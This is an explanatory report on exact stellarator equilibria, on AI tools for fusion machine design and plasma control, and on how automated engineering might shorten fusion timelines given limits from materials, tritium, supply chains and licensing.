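The stretched plasma is good evidence that experts share blind spots. Solov'ev's solution was in print a year after Grad's conjecture, and the rest of the argument fits on a page. Researchers in both plasma physics and fluid dynamics could have found it, because the same equations describe the steady flow of an ideal fluid. Some fusion theorists had looked in the right area. Landreman cites studies from 2020 and 2024 that slightly distort a symmetric plasma, but their approximations hold only for small distortions.

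The alternative explanation is that few people were looking for a formula. Designers didn't need an exact equilibrium because their computer codes found approximate ones. The mathematicians who studied the conjecture mostly wanted to prove that solutions do or don't exist. The stretch is also easy only in hindsight. In most symmetric plasmas it would upset the balance of forces, so someone who tried it on one of those would probably have given up. It works on Solov'ev's plasma because the field lines behave like springs, and nobody had a particular reason to look for that property.

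Neglect probably explains more of the delay than a blind spot does. By July, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues had planned their own route to a counterexample using solutions from the 1990s, so people could see past Grad's argument once they worked on it seriously. But the two explanations overlap, since a famous conjecture that no solutions exist discourages people from looking for one. Landreman's discovery doesn't show how often a model would succeed on such a question, because researchers rarely publish failed attempts. The quick follow-ups are weak evidence of this too, because the researchers already knew that solutions existed.

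### What is still open

The 2021 version of the conjecture is false, but Grad's original worry about a "general class" of equilibria remains partly unresolved. In most of the new constructions, the calculation determines the shape of the plasma's edge, whereas stellarator designers usually choose the edge first and then compute the equilibrium inside it. De Lacy and Sato warn that fixing the edge as well as their other inputs may impose too many conditions. Nobody has shown that an arbitrary asymmetric edge contains a smooth equilibrium with nested surfaces.

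Landreman also asks whether an asymmetric plasma can have exact quasisymmetry, in which the strength of the field, though not its direction, follows a symmetric pattern. This helps keep fast particles inside the machine. Several of his other questions already have answers, including those about stellarator symmetry and the number of repeats. For knotted plasmas, Enciso and colleagues have infinitely smooth solutions only when the twist is the same on every surface. When the twist varies, their solutions can have any finite degree of smoothness.

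An equilibrium can be unstable, like a pencil standing on its point. Issan and colleagues prove in their November paper that all three of their families are unstable, because some small displacements of the plasma release energy and would therefore grow. These plasmas also have either no twist or a whole-number twist, and they are not reactor designs.

### What the formulas are for

The practical use of these exact solutions is to test software. Stellarator designers compute equilibria with codes such as VMEC and DESC, which assume nested surfaces and adjust the plasma's shape until the forces almost balance. Designers previously had no exact solution to compare the results with for a ring that has a useful twist but no rotational symmetry. Now they can give a code the edge and pressure of Landreman's plasma and compare the computed field with the formula at every point. Landreman has published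 scripts that do this, and the numerical equilibria match the exact solution.

The follow-ups can test parts of the codes that his formulas can't. Codes often assume stellarator symmetry because it halves the number of unknowns, so testing the full calculation requires an example without that symmetry. The November formulas cover the numbers of repeats that real machines use. For one of their families, Issan and colleagues also worked out the magnetic field in a thin layer outside the plasma, which can be used to test codes that calculate the plasma's edge for a given set of magnets instead of starting from a known edge.

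## What has AI done so far in the design and control of fusion machines?

AI now helps designers search for better fusion machines, nearly always in simulation. It also helps control the plasma inside existing machines, where researchers find out within seconds whether the method works.

In press releases, "AI" tends to cover ordinary optimisers, language-model agents and learned controllers. A learned controller is a neural network trained in advance, usually in a simulator, to turn measurements into commands.

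### Why designing a stellarator is a search

Stellarator designers usually work in two stages. First they adjust the shape of the plasma's surface until a code predicts that the plasma will hold its heat and fast particles. Then they look for coils that can produce the required magnetic field.

Each coil is a closed loop in space. Designers commonly describe its shape by adding up waves of increasing frequency in each of the three directions. With 16 frequencies, describing one coil takes 99 numbers, so a set of four different coils takes nearly 400.

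Very different coils can produce almost the same field, and most of them would be impractical to build. The design aims also conflict. Coils that reproduce the field accurately tend to be long and sharply bent, which makes them expensive and hard to wind. Moving them away from the plasma leaves room for the breeding blanket, but fine details of the field fade with distance, so the coils have to bend more to compensate. Designers traditionally give each aim a weight and tune the weights by hand, and the right weights differ from one plasma to the next.

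### An automatic search for coils

*A proof-of-concept for automated AI-driven stellarator coil optimization* (Kaptanoglu and Gil, 2026) automates the second stage. The user supplies the plasma's shape and a few basic settings. The program places circular coils around the plasma so that they don't touch it or link with one another, and sets the current to give the right average field. An ordinary optimiser then reshapes the coils and adjusts the weights in its objective automatically. Other codes check the result, for example by following field lines to see whether the nested surfaces survive and counting how many fast particles escape. The program then scores the design and posts it on a public leaderboard.

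Another part of the program chooses which searches to run next, using either a genetic algorithm or a language model. The genetic algorithm makes half of each batch by randomly changing the settings of the best earlier designs and draws new settings for the rest. The language model uses the history of past runs, the likely reasons for failures and excerpts from a few dozen papers. With either method, the program stops if more than 60% of recent runs fail.

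The genetic algorithm produced 443 coil sets for one well-studied plasma shape. The most interesting set has only three coil shapes, each repeated four times around the machine. Fewer coils leave more room for heating systems and instruments. The table compares this set, at reactor size, with an earlier three-coil design that Gil had helped to optimise. The field error is the average strength of the magnetic field passing through the plasma's surface, as a share of the whole field. It would be zero for perfect coils.

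| Property | Automatic search | Earlier design |
|---|---|---|
| Total length of the three coil shapes | 157.5 m | 182.0 m |
| Radius of the tightest bend | 3.6 m | 1.9 m |
| Smallest gap between coils | 1.50 m | 1.49 m |
| Smallest gap between coils and plasma | 2.95 m | 2.74 m |
| Field error | 0.19% | 0.09% |
| Largest force on each turn of a coil | 0.32 MN per metre | 0.22 MN per metre |

The new coils are shorter and much less sharply bent, but the field error has doubled and the largest force is 45% higher. Kaptanoglu and Gil nevertheless call the forces comparable. They put the saving in superconductor at about 17%, or 60 kilometres. Both designs have 496 turns in each coil, so the coil lengths imply a saving of only 13%. The search therefore found a different compromise, which is useful if a reactor can tolerate the larger field error.

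No agent found this design. Kaptanoglu and Gil have not yet built up a set of results from the language model, mainly because they lack steady funding for its use. But language models wrote most of the program's code, which fits the idea that agents may help science most by writing simulators and optimisers for non-specialists.

### Adding stress to the search

Engineers usually check the stress in the coils after the optimiser has finished. Kaptanoglu and Gil included the stress calculation in the optimisation, which they believe nobody had done before for stellarator coils. The software calculates the magnetic force on each small element of a coil, and the optimiser penalises designs with a high average stress.

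On one test design, this cut the peak movement of the coils from about 16 centimetres to about 1 and the stress by roughly a factor of ten, but it made the field less accurate.

The calculation is slow because the optimiser needs the effect of each shape number on the stress, which it finds by changing the numbers one at a time and recalculating. For four coils with a total of 204 shape numbers, one stress calculation on a coarse mesh took 27 milliseconds, but finding all the effects took 6.7 seconds, or 52 seconds on the finest mesh. Finding the effects on the field error took 0.05 seconds. Photonics engineers use methods that find all such effects at once, and these might make detailed stress calculations practical for coils.

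The coils in the model are made of a single uniform material and rest on springs at the bottom. This is much simpler than a real support structure, so the stress values will change once somebody designs the supports. The stress penalty is off by default, and Kaptanoglu and Gil report no stress values for the three-coil design. They also leave out the choice of plasma shape, the blanket and the cost of the plant.

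Their tests also show that a good design depends on accurately made coils. In a baseline design for a machine with a radius of 1 metre, random errors of 1.38 millimetres in the coils doubled the optimiser's measure of field error on average. A search can favour designs that tolerate such errors, but a workshop still has to make the coils to within the design's tolerance.

### Agents that design fuel capsules

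Language-model agents have a larger role in inertial fusion. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which runs the National Ignition Facility, built a system called MADA (Multi-Agent Design Assistant). Shachar, Sterbentz and colleagues used it to design fuel capsules (*Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy*, 2025).

In the facility's experiments, lasers heat the inside of a small metal can, which fills with X-rays. The X-rays burn off the outer shell of a fuel capsule, driving shock waves inwards. The shocks crush a layer of frozen deuterium and tritium that surrounds a ball of the same fuel in gas form. The gas becomes a hot spot, and if it is hot and dense enough, the burn spreads into the frozen fuel. MADA varied five dimensions of the capsule: the size of the gas region and the thicknesses of the frozen fuel and of three layers in the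 shell.

The work went in this order:

1. A person described the task in ordinary language and gave the allowed range of each dimension.
2. Agents prepared the input files for a physics code and ran about 3,000 simulations on a supercomputer.
3. The system trained a surrogate model on the results. This took about an hour on four processors.
4. An agent proposed 20 capsules, and the surrogate predicted how each would implode.
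5. The agent looked at the predictions as pictures, including a graph of the fuel's temperature against its density times its radius. A curve on that graph marks where ignition begins.
6. The agent explained what had worked and proposed 20 more, for nine rounds in all.

In one example, 1 of the first 20 capsules crossed the ignition curve, followed by 15 of the next 20 and all 20 in the last round. In the successful designs, the gas region grew from 358 micrometres to about 560 micrometres, and the ice grew from 55 micrometres to about 68 micrometres.

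Shachar and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary optimiser would also have succeeded, which is very likely with only five numbers to vary and a fast surrogate. They think the agent's advantages are that it can explain its choices, take advice from experts and work towards a loosely stated goal. This could matter in capsule design, where aiming simply for the most energy may produce a capsule that fails after small changes.

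The simulations were also one-dimensional, so they treated every capsule as a perfect sphere and left out the ripples that can tear a real one apart. The search relied on the surrogate, and Shachar and colleagues don't describe a final check of the best capsule with the full physics code. Their work therefore shows that agents can run a design study from start to finish, but it is weak evidence on whether the capsule would ignite. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has announced that its agents "automate and accelerate" fusion experiments, but this study's experiments were all done on a computer.

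### What happened when MADA got harder problems

In *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing*, Menon, Jekel and colleagues (2026) then tried the system on the ripples that grow where a shock wave crosses the boundary between two materials, or where a light material pushes on a heavy one.

One test compared AI agents with an ordinary optimiser. Each had to choose four numbers that set the shape of a copper surface, so as to reduce the jet of metal that forms when a shock hits it. The agents found the best possible shape in all five attempts, with fewer than 40 evaluations each. The optimiser made 100 attempts from random starting points, and many got stuck on worse shapes. But the best shape is flat, which a physicist could have guessed. When the aim was to make the jet as large as possible, the agents settled on a good shape and missed the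 best one.

The surrogate in this test runs in about 10 milliseconds, compared with 30 minutes for the full simulation. But training it took 1,024 simulations, or about 500 hours of computing if run one after another, while forty full simulations would have taken 20 hours. Training a surrogate is worthwhile when designers plan to use it many times, and much less so for a single search by an efficient agent.

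The largest test had ten variables and about 1,800 simulations, each taking 10 to 15 minutes. The goal was to keep a heavy fluid and a light one from mixing. After 200 runs spread across the whole range, the two best designs had different ripple patterns. The agents proposed refining both designs and trying each with the other's pattern.

One of these swaps used only 60 runs and produced the best design of the campaign, with a mixing score of 0.0179, compared with 0.0244 after the first 200 runs and 0.0202 after 1,000 runs spent refining the original leader. This is the best evidence that MADA's agents can plan a search well, although any good statistician might have suggested the same swap. Menon and colleagues did not run an ordinary optimiser on this problem, so it is unclear how much the agents improved on one.

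People approved each new set of runs before it started. Menon and colleagues had tried fully autonomous agents earlier and found that they wasted computing time on badly planned runs. They now recommend letting agents handle the routine work while experts decide on steps that use a lot of computing time. The system still seems to save a lot of labour. In another test, it completed 40 simulations in two rounds in about 40 minutes. Menon and colleagues estimate that a comparable study typically takes an expert days, but they did not time a person doing the same job.

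### What fusion companies have promised

Companies describe more ambitious uses of AI but have published fewer results. Google DeepMind has written TORAX, an open-source program that simulates how heat, particles and current move through the core of a tokamak. It also calculates how small changes to its inputs would change the result, which makes it easy to connect to an optimiser.

In October 2025 DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems. The plan includes searching for efficient and reliable ways to run SPARC by using TORAX with either reinforcement learning, which would train a controller, or AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to rewrite programs. SPARC is still under construction, so these methods have not been tested on it.

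The same is true of SPARC's digital twin, a simulation that engineers keep matched to a particular machine by feeding it measurements. Commonwealth is building the twin with Nvidia and Siemens. It can already reflect how the parts fit together, but engineers can't check its predictions about the plasma until SPARC produces one. Kaptanoglu and Gil point out that such a twin also connects many simulation codes, each of which may take a lot of expertise to run, so they expect twins to be most useful when the twins can run on their own.

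Martin Kubie, chief engineer of Proxima Fusion, wrote in June 2026 that the company trains surrogate models on its own simulations, which lets it evaluate millions of candidate designs instead of hundreds. Engineers use the predictions to compare plasma performance, ease of manufacture and cost. Kubie doesn't say how accurate the surrogates are or how much better the resulting designs have become.

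He was more surprised by the effect of language models. More than 100 people at Proxima use GitHub, but only eight of them are professional software engineers. Mechanical engineers and magnet specialists who used to struggle with code now write their own design tools. The company has also worked with Google to build AlphaClaw, an agent that engineers can ask in their chat channels to look into a design question or analyse data.

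So far, Proxima's agents mostly help people write software. Hardware engineering still lacks the shared tooling that Kubie thinks agents need before they can lead design, and Proxima has not finished building its own. The post ends with a recruitment appeal, and it gives figures for how many people use the tools but none for what they have produced.

### Why control suits learned models

The plasma in a tokamak changes within thousandths of a second, so the magnets, heating and gas need constant adjustment. A focused person takes seconds to respond, according to a SciTechDaily article on work at Princeton, and the most detailed simulations take days or months. Tokamaks therefore already rely on automatic control.

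The conventional method uses magnetic measurements to work out the plasma's shape, which takes 1 to 2 milliseconds with the fastest codes. A standard feedback controller then compares this shape with the one the operators want, and responds to the size of the error, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. Engineers have to tune these responses for different plasma shapes.

A neural network can skip most of this because researchers do the slow work in advance, training it on a large number of simulated plasmas. During the experiment, it only has to multiply the measurements by fixed numbers and add up the results. Next Step Fusion, a company based in Luxembourg, tested a controller that needs about 38,000 multiplications for each decision, which one processor core can do in under 40 microseconds.

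The first well-known success came in 2022, when DeepMind and the Swiss institute EPFL used reinforcement learning to train a controller in a simulator, then ran it on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The controller took magnetic measurements directly and set the voltages on the coils.

A year later, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, listed the weaknesses of reinforcement learning compared with conventional control. It was less accurate, left small persistent errors and took a long time to learn each new task. Networks that receive only current measurements tend to leave persistent errors. A conventional controller adds up the error over time and increases its correction until the error disappears.

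Princeton researchers tested learned controllers on other problems. One controller used reinforcement learning to avoid an instability on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, as described in Nuclear Engineering International's *Researchers use AI to stabilise nuclear fusion reactions*. Another controlled bursts of energy from the plasma's edge on DIII-D and on KSTAR in South Korea, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Controller with Integrated Machine Learning Tweaks Fusion Plasmas in Real Time* (2024).

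### Five experiments on DIII-D

Researchers built most of these controllers separately, which made each one slow to install. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a common framework called PACMAN. It collects and checks the measurements, runs the models, lets controllers choose actions, and applies fixed limits before sending any commands to the machine. Rothstein told SciTechDaily that installing the first model took months, but the second took a couple of days.

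The researchers describe five experiments on DIII-D. None of them used a language model.

| What the experiment controlled | What the learned model did | What chose the action | Length of the control loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma pressure and layers that slow the loss of heat | Chose the heating powers | The learned controller | 50 ms |
| Tearing modes | Estimated the chance that one would start | Thresholds set by people | Under 10 ms (target) |
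| Bursts from the plasma's edge | Estimated the chance of a burst | An existing controller | 2 ms |
| Waves driven by fast particles | Detected the waves | A simple feedback rule | About 5 ms (target) |
| Density and rotation across the plasma | Compressed the measurements into about ten numbers | An ordinary optimiser | 20 ms |

Only the first experiment used a learned controller, trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, to choose the actions. One network identified the state of the plasma and selected one of three others, which set the power of the particle beams and microwaves. In the other four experiments, a network estimated something about the plasma, and the researchers used a more familiar method to choose the actions. These four systems are easier to understand and adjust, because an engineer can change a threshold without retraining anything.

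Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026) quotes Rothstein saying that the whole system typically runs in about 20 milliseconds. That matches the density and rotation experiment, but loop times ranged from 2 to 50 milliseconds across the experiments. The networks were usually much faster, running in under a millisecond in four of the five experiments, so the physical systems they controlled often affected loop time more than the computing did.

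The tearing-mode experiment shows why prediction can matter more than speed. In a tearing mode, magnetic surfaces break and rejoin into islands that let heat leak out. Conventional controllers can detect one only after it has started, but Nuclear News reports that the learned model predicted one about 200 milliseconds ahead. DIII-D's microwave mirrors take roughly 100 milliseconds to have an effect, so this warning leaves time to move them.

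When the predicted chance passed 10%, the system turned the first microwave source towards the surface at risk. At 20% it turned the second, and so on through the remaining sources. It also smoothed the predictions over time so that one bad measurement would not trigger a change.

PACMAN is too slow for the fastest failures, such as a sudden vertical movement of the whole plasma, and DIII-D uses faster controllers for those. If two controllers send conflicting commands, PACMAN sends neither and alerts the operators. If a measurement is missing, the controller that needs it does nothing. Rothstein and colleagues admit that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggest that future versions could shut the plasma down safely instead.

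The five experiments show that such controllers can run on a working tokamak. They are weaker evidence that the controllers beat conventional ones, because Rothstein and colleagues give no success rates or side-by-side comparisons. For most of the results, they refer readers to separate papers. People still chose the goals and adjusted the controllers between runs.

### Steering the magnets directly

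Next Step Fusion worked with the University of California San Diego and General Atomics to control the shape of DIII-D's plasma with a learned controller. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained the controller entirely in a simulator. Training a controller took an average of about 500,000 steps of one millisecond each, or a little over eight minutes of simulated plasma. This took less than a day on a small computer cluster.

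During training, the researchers added random errors to the measurements and varied the temperatures and starting currents, so that the controller would not depend on the simulator being exactly right. The reward depended mostly on whichever part of the shape was furthest from its target, which stopped the controller from neglecting one target to do well on another.

On DIII-D, the controller read the magnetic sensors and sent commands to 18 coils every 250 microseconds, the same rate as DIII-D's usual shape controller. Its advantages were that it did not need a separate calculation of the plasma's shape and that it reached its targets in the first discharge without further tuning. The researchers let it take over near the end of discharges so that it would not disturb other experiments.

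The first versions trained on simulated plasmas that cooled down during each run, because the simulator left out the extra heating. The real machine had more heating than they had trained on, so the plasma swelled and its outer edge moved noticeably closer to the wall.

Subbotin and colleagues then trained new versions using measured temperatures and densities, which they held steady during each run. The new versions kept the plasma in place when the heating changed and when frozen fuel pellets entered it. Across 11 discharges, the average distance from the target was usually no more than 1.2 centimetres for the plasma's edge and 0.7 centimetres for its centre.

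The X-point, where the magnetic field lines at the plasma's edge cross, was harder to control. It helps to direct the hot exhaust away from the main chamber. Its position was off by about 0.4 centimetres horizontally and about 4 centimetres vertically. The researchers attribute this to the electric current near the plasma's edge, which they had not controlled in training, so better simulation would probably help more than a better learning method.

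Each controller also worked with only one arrangement of DIII-D's coil connections, which can change when operators want a different plasma shape. This is a nuisance on a research machine that runs many kinds of experiment, but it would matter less in a power plant, which would run in a narrow range of conditions. A plant would also have fewer sensors and coils, because of the blanket and shielding. Subbotin and colleagues argue that learned control suits a plant for these reasons, but their experiments did not test it under those conditions.

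### Planning a discharge with a learned controller

Learned control can also help with design. Before an experiment, operators plan how the plasma's current, density and shape should change from its first moments to its steady state. They normally propose a plan, retune the controller, simulate the result and try again. Small changes often lose the plasma or overload a coil.

*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026), also from Next Step Fusion, describes one controller trained to follow many plans in simulated start-ups of EAST, a tokamak in China. Each run begins with a small plasma that touches the inner wall. The controller has to raise the current, enlarge the plasma and pull it away from the wall, so that the magnetic field can carry the exhaust to special plates. It then has to hold that state until the run ends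 after 1.2 seconds. Because one controller handles many plans, an operator can describe a plan in physical terms, such as a current of 300,000 amperes within 0.6 seconds, and test it in one simulation.

The researchers tried 1,024 plans. The plasma left the wall in 86% of them and stayed clear of it until the end in 58%. The controller succeeded to the end in about 74% of plans below 300,000 amperes, but in only 28% of those above. Adishchev and colleagues believe many of the failed plans were impossible for any controller without extra heating. They also found that, as a rough rule, success requires a plasma radius of at least 24 centimetres at 300,000 amperes and 34 centimetres at 350,000.

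A success rate of 58% would be far too low for running a machine, but it is more acceptable in planning, where a failure wastes only a simulation and shows which plans to avoid. It is less certain that the successes would work on EAST. Just before the plasma left the wall, the controller stretched it much faster than the plans asked. Adishchev and colleagues think this makes the change smoother, but they had also offered the controller a large reward for leaving the wall, which may explain the speed instead.

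The magnetic field in the simulated plasmas was also unusually twisted at the centre, with field lines going round the short way nearly twice for each turn the long way. In real tokamaks, more than one short turn per long turn normally sets off repeated collapses of the central temperature, which tend to reduce the twist. The simulator may therefore be missing an effect that would change how these plans turn out.

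## How much sooner and cheaper could automated engineering make fusion power?

Suppose that a fusion programme needs three build-test cycles of 4 years each, and that design takes 1.4 years of every cycle. Ordering parts, building the machine and running it take the other 2.6 years. These are round numbers for illustration. If *N* is the number of cycles, *D* the design time, *P* the time for physical work and *k* how many times faster design becomes, the programme takes

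*N* × (*D*/*k* + *P*) years.

| What changes | Years per cycle | Cycles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 12 years |
| Design becomes ten times as fast | 2.74 | 3 | 8.2 years |
| Designs work sooner, so one cycle drops out | 4 | 2 | 8.0 years |
| Both | 2.74 | 2 | 5.5 years |

Getting the design right one cycle earlier saves about as much time as designing ten times as fast. Going from ten times as fast to a hundred would save less than another five months over all three cycles.

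Skipping a whole cycle is less certain, though. A team can skip a prototype only if its simulations predict what the team would have learned from building it. Even chip designers, who have much better simulators than fusion engineers, rarely get a custom chip right in the first manufacturing run.

The calculation also assumes that nothing outside the cycles delays the programme. If the engineers need data that a materials laboratory can't deliver for ten years, they will have to wait for it even if they finish everything else in 5.5 years.

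### Current schedules and past delays

| Project | Earlier target | Newest target |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC (Commonwealth Fusion Systems) | Net energy gain in 2025 | Switch-on and net energy gain in 2027 |
| ARC, the same company's first power plant | – | On the grid in the early 2030s |
| Polaris (Helion's prototype) | Net electricity as soon as 2024 | Some electricity from fusion |
| Orion (Helion's first power plant) | Electricity for Microsoft by 2028 | "Initial operations" in 2028, full power in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest |
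| ITER | First plasma in 2018, later 2025 | Research from 2034, deuterium-tritium fuel from 2039 |
| STEP (Britain's planned plant) | 2040 | Early 2040s |

Commonwealth Fusion Systems was founded in 2018, so SPARC will have taken it about nine years. The company installed the first of 18 main magnets around the start of 2026 (Blum, 2026, *Fusion power nearly ready for prime time as Commonwealth builds first pilot*), and by September its chief science officer was calling the machine nearly complete (Khaleej Times, 2026, *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura*). The company hopes to reach net energy gain in the same year it switches SPARC on, which leaves little time to fix unexpected problems.

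ARC's design is based on physics models that passed peer review in June 2026, according to IBTimes Australia's *Hyundai Joins Bill Gates-Backed Fusion Startup Commonwealth Fusion Systems*. The models predict about 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power and 400 megawatts of electricity for sale. Reviewers can check the models against existing tokamaks, but SPARC will be the first test in the conditions that matter for ARC.

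Helion, an American company backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, squeezes plasma with short magnetic pulses and plans to recover electricity directly from the magnets. Helion (2025) said in July that it was on track to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028. *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that the company has since removed that prediction from its website. A Helion executive told a conference that the plant would not reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028, though the contract requires it to connect to the grid and begin operating by the end of that year. Helion has also lowered its aim for the Polaris machine from net electricity to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which a machine can do while using far more electricity than it makes.

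ITER's start date has moved from 2025 to 2034, but the project has also changed what it will do first. The 2025 target was for a brief, low-energy test with hydrogen in an incomplete machine. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) explains that research will now start in 2034 with more of the components in place. Full magnetic energy moves from 2033 to 2036, and deuterium-tritium operation from 2035 to 2039. Deuterium-tritium operation, the milestone that matters most for power plants, is therefore delayed by about four years, compared with nine for the start date.

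The planned date for the British plant, STEP, has moved least, but nobody has started to build it. *Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes* (Griffin, Wallace and Brown, 2026), an essay for Google DeepMind, puts the start of operation in the early 2040s.

Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, rules out a fusion plant on the grid within the next five to ten years, according to Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă”*, a Romanian summary of a *Financial Times* report. If he is right, Helion will miss its target date and Commonwealth probably will too. He works for the slower public project, so he isn't neutral, but SPARC, Polaris and ITER have all missed earlier targets.

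Automated design would have prevented only some of these delays. ITER attributes them to the pandemic, components that proved harder to make than expected, quality problems in design and manufacturing, and over-optimistic planning. Better design tools might have caught some of the quality problems, but they would not have kept factories open during the pandemic.

Helion's difficulty may lie in the physics. Neuhauser describes two 2026 papers critical of its approach. In one, Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Helion's Polaris probably can't produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Helion's approach also requires the fuel's nuclei to stay much hotter than the electrons around them, and in the other paper, Karl Lackner found that they probably won't. Helion replies that it recovers energy far more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and that it finishes each pulse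 before the nuclei cool. AI agents could quickly test both sides' claims in simulations, but Helion shares much less about its research than its competitors do, so outsiders would have to guess many of the inputs.

### Neutron damage

Neutrons from deuterium-tritium fusion carry about 14 million electronvolts, compared with an average of about 2 million for fission neutrons. They knock atoms out of place in the surrounding steel and create helium inside it, which can make the metal brittle. Engineers' existing data come from fission neutrons and do not fully cover the energies and temperatures in a fusion plant, according to Europa Press' *Comienzan en Escúzar (Granada) las obras del edificio*.

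IFMIF-DONES, a particle accelerator under construction near Granada in Spain, should fill that gap by producing neutrons of roughly the right energy. Workers began preparing the ground in 2026, and the main building should be ready for the accelerator's components at the end of 2029 (Europa Press, *El Ayuntamiento de Escúzar (Granada) concede licencia de obras*). The partners must then install and test the equipment, so the first irradiated samples can't arrive before the 2030s. Damage to the samples builds up with the number of neutrons that hit them, and software can't make the accelerator produce neutrons faster than its design allows.

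AI could shorten this work by reducing the number of irradiation rounds. Scientists are already training surrogate models to predict a candidate material's strength and radiation resistance over its lifetime, as Griffin and colleagues describe. Better predictions might let engineers find a good steel in two rounds instead of three. But the surrogates are limited by the same gap in the data as the engineers, because they learn from simulations that nobody has fully checked against fusion neutrons.

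A company can also choose not to wait for the accelerator. If ARC meets its date, it will start at about the same time as the accelerator or earlier, so its owners will have to use materials that nobody has tested at full dose and replace the most exposed parts often. This is faster, but the replacements reduce running time, which largely determines the price of the electricity.

### Tritium

Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases 17.6 million electronvolts. To produce 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power for a full year, ARC would burn about 62 kilograms of tritium. The world's civilian stock, most of it from heavy-water fission reactors, is only a few tens of kilograms. ARC could not buy enough tritium to run for a year, so it has to make its own.

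A fusion plant would make its tritium in the breeding blanket, where neutrons strike lithium and turn it into tritium and helium. Each fusion reaction supplies only one neutron, and the steel absorbs some neutrons while others escape through openings. Designers therefore add beryllium or lead, which release two neutrons when a fast one hits them. The breeding ratio is the amount of tritium made for each unit burned.

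Small changes in the breeding ratio strongly affect how quickly a fusion industry could grow. Suppose each new plant needs 5 kilograms of tritium to start and holds the same amount while running. Tritium decays by about 5.5% a year, so the plant loses about 0.3 kilograms annually. With a breeding ratio of 1.05, it makes a surplus of about 3.1 kilograms a year, keeps 2.8 after decay, and can supply another plant in under two years. With a ratio of 1.01, that takes about fifteen years.

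Automated design could be very valuable because software can calculate neutrons' paths well, and a search over blanket shapes that raised the tritium breeding ratio from 1.01 to 1.05 would speed up growth about eightfold. Recovering tritium faster would also help, because each plant would need a smaller stock. Software can't yet establish whether a blanket will corrode, leak or hold on to its tritium after years of use. ITER will not run on tritium until 2039, and nobody had built a full-scale blanket by 2025, so engineers will probably have to learn this from the first power plants.

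### Tape, steel and switches

ARC's magnets use high-temperature superconducting tape, which carries very large currents without resistance when cold. In September 2026 Commonwealth ordered 10,000 kilometres of it from the Japanese manufacturer Fujikura, a record for a single order. Khaleej Times reports that Fujikura is expanding its factory and that deliveries could begin within one to two years. Commonwealth declined to say how much tape each plant needs.

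Manufacturers measure tape by the current it can carry multiplied by its length. SPARC contains about 1.5 billion ampere-metres. The new order has roughly twice as much, or 3 billion, which means its tape can carry about 300 amperes on average. If AI helped Fujikura raise that current by 10%, the same magnets would need about 9% less tape. Improving the tape may be a better use of AI than redesigning the magnets, because a factory that makes thousands of kilometres of one product gets quick feedback on every change to its process.

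Large steel parts give much slower feedback. ITER's plasma chamber consists of nine wedge-shaped sectors, each weighing 440 tonnes, with tolerances of less than a few millimetres. Europe's five took 16 years, more than 2 million hours of work (over 1,100 person-years at 1,800 hours a year) and 750 kilometres of welding beads, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026).

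The manufacturers used AI to cross-check factory measurements, but they mainly credit planning and good manufacturing practice. They delivered all five sectors within the last two years and drew on South Korea's experience of building the other four, so most of the learning seems to have happened before the first European sector left the factory. AI might shorten that learning period by spotting bad welds earlier or passing lessons between factories. It would help much less with a plant that needs only one of each part, because no later part could benefit from the lessons.

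Some supplies depend on very few companies. Helion says only suppliers outside the United States make the semiconductor switches its magnets need, according to OKDiario's *Hasta 175 millones de dólares para fabricar chips en casa*. In October 2026 the American government signed a letter of intent to give Helion up to $175 million to develop its own switches. The programme lasts three years, and Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, said its results would come too late for Orion's launch. Automated design has gone further in chips than in most products, so agents could plausibly speed up the design of these switches, but building the production line would still take time.

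### Construction and licences

ITER's engineers think AI can help soonest with construction. Simon McIntosh of ITER told a workshop in April 2026 that "help with construction is something we can use today". According to ITER, he expects better decisions to speed up the schedule and remove risks. An AI assistant called Lucy already finds engineering records for staff in seconds. Antonio Policicchio of NTT Data Italy described using laser scans to track progress, and expects AI to be one of the main ways to reduce delays on the project. Nobody has yet measured how much time any of this has saved.

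ITER's assembly has recently gone faster than planned, which is some evidence that the schedule can shrink. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that the team installed the sixth of the nine modules of the machine's core almost six months early. In late November, the crew lowered the seventh between two others with less than 5 centimetres to spare on each side, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The last two modules should follow by the second quarter of 2027. Practice probably explains much of the gain, since every lift resembles the one before.

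Licensing can stop a project that is otherwise ready. In early 2022 the French nuclear regulator briefly halted ITER's assembly over concerns about radiation shielding, according to Physics World. The European Commission plans to propose safety rules for future fusion plants by 2030, according to UA.News' *EU unveils strategy for commercial fusion power plants by 2034*. The Commission's 2034 target is for a legal, industrial and financial framework, not a promise of electricity by then, as Feore (2026) explains in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global*. The United States moved earlier, in 2023, when its Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose to treat fusion machines more like particle accelerators than like fission reactors.

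AI agents could draft safety documents and find gaps in them much faster than people can, and regulators could use agents to check the calculations. But regulators also need evidence about how materials age and how much tritium escapes, which comes from slow experiments. Governments must also consult the public and pass laws. I expect AI to remove months of paperwork but leave most of the waiting in place.

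### Data that nobody can easily use

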